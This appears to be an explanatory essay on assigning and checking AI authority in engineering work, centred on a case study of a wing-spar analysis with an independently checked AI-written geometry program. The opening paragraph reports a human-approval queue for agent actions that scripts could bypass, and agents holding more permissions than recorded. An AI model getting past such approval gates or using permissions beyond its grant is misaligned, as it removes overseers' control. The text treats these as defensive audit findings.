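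A system may also have more authority than its record shows. Jarmak built a queue to hold an agent's actions for human approval, but an audit later found ways around it, including scripts that let actions through when a required component was missing. Zeltser recommends regularly comparing a sample of recorded grants with the permissions in force, and tracking how long any mismatch lasts. One common cause may be that an agent uses the same account for several workflows, so permission to delete records in one lets it delete them in all. If the organisation cannot enforce a limit through software or a manual check, Zeltser would lower the grant to a level it can enforce. Because settings can be wrong, the organisation should also have the agent attempt a forbidden action on a test system and confirm that the attempt fails.

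## A full assignment: structural analysis of a wing spar

Tan applied the classification procedure to a complete engineering assignment, the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. The study is small, but Tan published the checks, the results and the reasons for each decision in enough detail for readers to follow the whole assignment.

A spar is the main beam inside a wing. It runs from the fuselage towards the wing tip and carries much of the load in flight. In the I-beam design described in *Wing Ribs*, a US Army training text, a deep vertical plate called the web joins two strips that take the bending loads. Tan calls these strips flanges. Tan's spar is a tapered aluminium segment 2.4 metres long, with four holes in the web and three stiffeners. In the computer model, one end is clamped and a load pushes on the other.

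The analysis must show that the spar will not bend permanently or buckle. Engineers test this at the limit load, the highest load they expect in service, and again with a safety margin. For large aircraft, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Strength and deformation* (2010) sets the usual safety factor at 1.5. Tan used loads of 1.0 and 1.5 times the limit load, plus smaller loads in the opposite direction. The pass criteria were Tan's own, and meeting them does not certify the spar.

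### An audit of the first attempt

Before starting the controlled run, Tan audited the record of an April 2026 run of the same analysis. Of the 22 items Tan classified, 14 were AI drafts or outputs that needed a person's acceptance, six were human judgements with AI advice, and two were calculations by established tools. None was ready to operate under the framework.

The old record presented some checks as formal or statistical verification, but on the surviving evidence they were human decisions that nobody had properly recorded. "Not ready" did not mean that the engineering was wrong. The forces in the original calculation balanced almost perfectly, but the record cited no evidence that the solver was valid for this kind of problem.

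The audit also identified gaps. Tan built a program to measure the AI-generated geometry, and used fixed programs to extract the results and assemble the report's numbers. One of the 22 items had been a change to a criterion. Before the controlled run, Tan fixed the criteria, tools and material data and recorded digital fingerprints of 61 files, so that any later change would show.

### Seventeen units of work

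All 17 units in the controlled run were ready before it began. Tan warns against comparing this with the audit's zero out of 22, because the two runs divided the work differently.

| Unit of work | AI's contribution | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify the geometry | Proposed starting values | C (adjudicate) | The dimensions are a design choice |
| Write the geometry program | Wrote it | A | A program can measure the result |
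| Judge the rest of the geometry | Compiled evidence | C (adjudicate) | The measurements don't show whether it suits the analysis |
| Divide the spar into a mesh | None | D | A scripted tool does this |
| Judge the mesh | Compiled evidence, proposed findings | C (assist) | An engineer decides whether it is fine enough |
| Write and check solver input files | None | D | Fixed programs do both |
| Choose loads and simplifications | Compiled evidence | C (assist) | An engineer decides how to represent the real spar |
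| Run the finite-element calculation | None | D | An established solver does this |
| Judge the analysis | Compiled evidence, proposed findings | C (assist) | A completed calculation may still use a poor model |
| Extract and check results | None | D | Fixed programs do both |
| Interpret results | Compiled evidence, proposed findings | C (assist) | An engineer decides what the figures mean |
| Write the acceptance criteria | Helped to draft them | C (adjudicate) | No program can confirm that they match the requirement |
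| Apply the criteria | None | D | The comparison is itself the task |
| Assemble the report's numbers | None | D | A fixed program does this |
| Write the report's text | Drafted it | C (adjudicate) | An engineer judges whether it is sound |
| Respond to unresolved criteria | Compiled evidence, proposed findings | C (assist) | The rules have not settled the question |
| Review the whole study | Compiled evidence, proposed findings | C (assist) | An engineer decides what the study supports |

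AI contributed to 11 units, but its work could pass without a person's decision in only one of them. Type B, the statistical gate, does not suit a one-off analysis, and no unit fell into Type E.

These types correspond only roughly to the four levels of authority.

| Type | Closest level | Where the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A | Enforce, for the checker | Nobody can override a rejection, but a person can still reject geometry that the checker accepts |
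| C (adjudicate) | Advise | The AI may supply a finished draft, which is easier to approve than to replace |
| C (assist) | Advise | Where the AI only compiled evidence, it informed |
| D | None for the AI | Conventional tools supply figures (inform) or stop the work when a check fails (enforce) |

Tan calls the geometry checker a gate, but it enforces its criterion, since even an engineer's replacement program would have to pass the same checks. The program that applies the stress criteria is closer to a gate in the sense used here, because it withholds a pass and refers the question to an engineer, although the engineer cannot change its result.

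### The geometry program and its 23 checks

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that draws the spar and saves it in a standard 3D design format. The model worked from a fixed prompt, without access to the checker, a reference program or any results. It wrote the program in 39.7 seconds, and the program ran in 39.2 seconds.

The checker loaded the saved file afresh and measured the geometry, so it did not depend on anything the AI's program reported about itself.

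| What the checker examined | Checks | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Units, successful loading and valid surfaces | 3 | Exact |
| Number and type of surfaces and holes | 3 | Exact |
| Position and outline of flanges and web | 4 | 0.001 mm |
| Position, size and direction of holes | 3 | 0.001 mm for position and size |
| Position and outline of stiffeners | 4 | 0.001 mm |
| Surface areas | 4 | One part in a million |
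| Overall dimensions | 2 | 0.001 mm |

The program passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. If it had failed, the model would have had two more attempts, and would have been told only which requirements it had missed. If those attempts had failed too, an engineer would have written a program that had to pass the same checks. The work would have stopped if that program had also failed.

Tan had no mathematical proof that the checker was sound and relied on a code review and tests. In the main suite of 32 cases, every case with a stated expectation gave the expected result. The checker rejected all 15 deliberately damaged versions of the geometry, including one with a hole 1 mm out of place and one that printed the correct overall dimensions despite a misplaced hole. Tan chose these faults, so the rejections are only weak evidence that the checker would catch faults nobody thought of.

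The checker also had to run unfamiliar code. In testing, it caught attempts to use the network, write files elsewhere and start another program. Tan did not demonstrate operating-system-level isolation, which a company that routinely runs such code should have.

The checks cannot show that the specified dimensions are good. The AI suggested some of those dimensions and Tan adopted them, so the AI influenced both the geometry and the standard for judging it. Tan separately accepted the geometry as adequate for the study.

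### A calculation that stayed with conventional software

Finite-element analysis divides a structure into small pieces and calculates how they deform together. Tan used CalculiX, an established solver, and saw no benefit that would justify replacing it with AI.

Tan ran 21 calculations. Twelve covered the four loads on each of three meshes, which had 3,218, 12,152 and 47,046 pieces. Six tested for buckling, two checked the buckling results under a doubled load, and one accounted for how large movements change the spar's response. Before the solver started, a separate program made 33 to 35 checks on each input file. All the files passed, and the calculations all finished without errors or warnings.

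In the 12 basic calculations, the forces and moments (turning effects) balanced within the set tolerances. In the large-movement calculation, the moments were out by about 0.02%, twice the permitted error, apparently because of a simplification in how the model applied the load at the tip. Tan had anticipated that this simplification might not hold and had decided beforehand that an engineer must judge the comparison, whatever it showed. The comparison was favourable, but Tan did not count it as a pass.

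The solver can calculate the model's response correctly even if the model represents a wing poorly. For example, the spar in the model buckled by bending sideways and twisting, which it could do because nothing supported it from the side. In an aircraft, the surrounding structure could change that result.

### Low stresses that did not count as a pass

Engineers repeat a calculation on finer meshes to see whether the answer settles. Tan measured the change between the medium and fine meshes as

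c = |fine − medium| / |fine|

and allowed at most 5% for stress and 1% for buckling. The stresses below are for 1.5 times the limit load, in megapascals (MPa).

| Result | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Requirement | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flange stress | 182.6 | 246.5 | 25.9% | At most 469 | No |
| Stiffener stress | 98.4 | 117.8 | 16.4% | At most 462 | No |
| Web stress | 177.5 | 183.9 | 3.5% | At most 462 | Yes |
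| Buckling factor, main direction | 4.840 | 4.835 | 0.1% | At least 1.5 | Yes |
| Buckling factor, opposite direction | 12.099 | 12.086 | 0.1% | At least 1.5 | Yes |

The spar passed the buckling checks in both directions. The flange stress was 53% of the level at which the metal would start to bend permanently, but the spar did not meet the stress criteria under any of the four loads, because each criterion required settled values for all three parts.

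A stress value that is still rising as the mesh is refined is a poor basis for a safety margin. The flange stress rose by 35% from the medium mesh to the fine one. If it rose by the same proportion with each further refinement, it would exceed 469 MPa at the third. That wouldn't prove the real spar was weak, because a sharp corner or an artificial clamp in a model can produce a local stress that keeps growing as the mesh gets finer.

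Tan had expected this at the clamped end and excluded the last 0.2 metres there from the flange measure. But the highest remaining stress was at the other end, where the load enters the spar. The approved rule did not account for that region, which is a clear example of a fidelity gap.

After recording the verdicts, Tan looked at the flange with 0.2 metres excluded at both ends. The stress there was about 180 MPa and changed by only 0.2%. An engineer might reasonably conclude that the middle of the flange has plenty of margin. But the stiffener stress still changed by 13% without the areas next to the flanges, so rewriting the rule would not have justified declaring a pass.

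The program therefore referred the stress criteria to human judgement, and Tan decided that the evidence was not good enough to resolve them. Tan kept the design and the criteria unchanged, recorded the limitation and left a better model for a future run.

### An AI draft that needed acceptance

A fixed program assembled and checked the numbers in the engineering report, and an AI system drafted the text. The text could enter the report only after Tan had accepted it, with or without revisions. The framework also required a record of who accepted the draft, why, what evidence they consulted and what the AI had contributed.

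Tan doesn't report how many corrections were made or how long they took, so the study can't show how well this step worked. The acceptance criteria are a better test, because they also began as an AI-assisted draft, which Tan approved before any results existed. Tan missed that the stress rule didn't allow for the loaded end of the spar, which a second engineer might have noticed.

### What a single run can establish

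The run shows that someone can apply the framework to real engineering work, and that rules fixed in advance can prevent an unjustified pass when the figures look favourable. It provides much less evidence about reliability. Tan designed the framework, divided the work, approved the criteria, reviewed the checker's code and made the decisions in all ten human units, so a misunderstanding of Tan's could have passed through every stage.

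One success at the first attempt is weak evidence of the AI's reliability. At 95% confidence, it rules out only failure rates above 95%. Similar models have been less consistent in repeated trials. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested models on 17 finite-element programming tasks, five times each. When Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its code in a simple agent system, the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts was 96.5%, but the chance of three successes was 77.1%. These tasks differed from drawing a spar, so the figures do not estimate the success rate in Tan's study.

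The same research supports keeping the checker separate from the AI that writes the program. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 failed submissions that agents had tested themselves, and AI judges found that in 28.5% of them the tests shared an error with the code. When one model wrote the code and another tested it without seeing the source, the chance of three successes rose to as much as 88.8%. Tan's checker was similarly separate, but the run did not test what happens after a rejection.

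It is also unclear whether this job needed AI. Tan already had a reference program that passed the geometry checks, and made no comparison with ordinary engineering practice. Preparing the checker, tests and records must have taken far longer than the 40 seconds the model took to write its program. That effort might be worthwhile if a company could adapt the same checks to many spars, but Tan does not claim any savings of time or money.

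Tan does not claim that the whole workflow is safe. If each of 17 units were right 99% of the time and their errors were independent, all 17 would be right in only 84% of runs. Later checks may catch some earlier errors, but they can miss an error in a shared assumption. For example, if Tan had specified too small a load, every program could have worked correctly and still analysed the wrong case.

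### A more demanding test

In a stronger study, several engineers would first divide and classify the same workflow separately. They would then use the system several times on each of many different spars and record how often the checker accepted the AI's work, how often independent experts found serious faults in accepted work, and how well the fallback handled rejected cases.

Repeated trials are feasible. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) tested an AI agent that prepares load data for structural analysis at GKN Aerospace, a maker of jet engine parts. The agent succeeded in all ten runs of one task, which rules out failure rates above about 26% for that task at 95% confidence. Two engineers also used it successfully, one delegating the whole job and the other checking each step, but the study had no group working without the agent. In building design, *Verification-driven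 closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) included 220 runs of a language model given a single prompt without the rest of the system. Comparing the full system with such runs can show what the added checks contribute, but not whether the system beats ordinary engineers.

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues propose having the same engineers work with and without the agent, and measuring accuracy, time and confidence. The engineers should get different but equally difficult problems in the two conditions. *MarkovSim* (2026), a study of AI agents that run engineering simulations, notes that one expert cannot review three runs of the same problem independently. That study used a software reviewer with no memory of earlier runs, but a study of human judgement would need a different reviewer for each run.

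Serious errors may be so rare that comparing the two processes would take many analyses. If ordinary practice left a serious error in 10% of analyses and the new process left one in 5%, researchers would need about 435 analyses per process for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting errors would take less work. If one process caught 60% of them and the other caught 80%, about 80 planted errors per process would be enough. The planted errors should include wrong loads and unsuitable simplifications as well as misplaced holes, because Tan's geometry checker was built to catch only the last kind.

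Finally, engineers could build some of the spars, load them and compare the measured strains and buckling loads with the predictions. This would test whether the model describes a real spar, which none of the 23 geometry checks or 21 completed calculations can establish.
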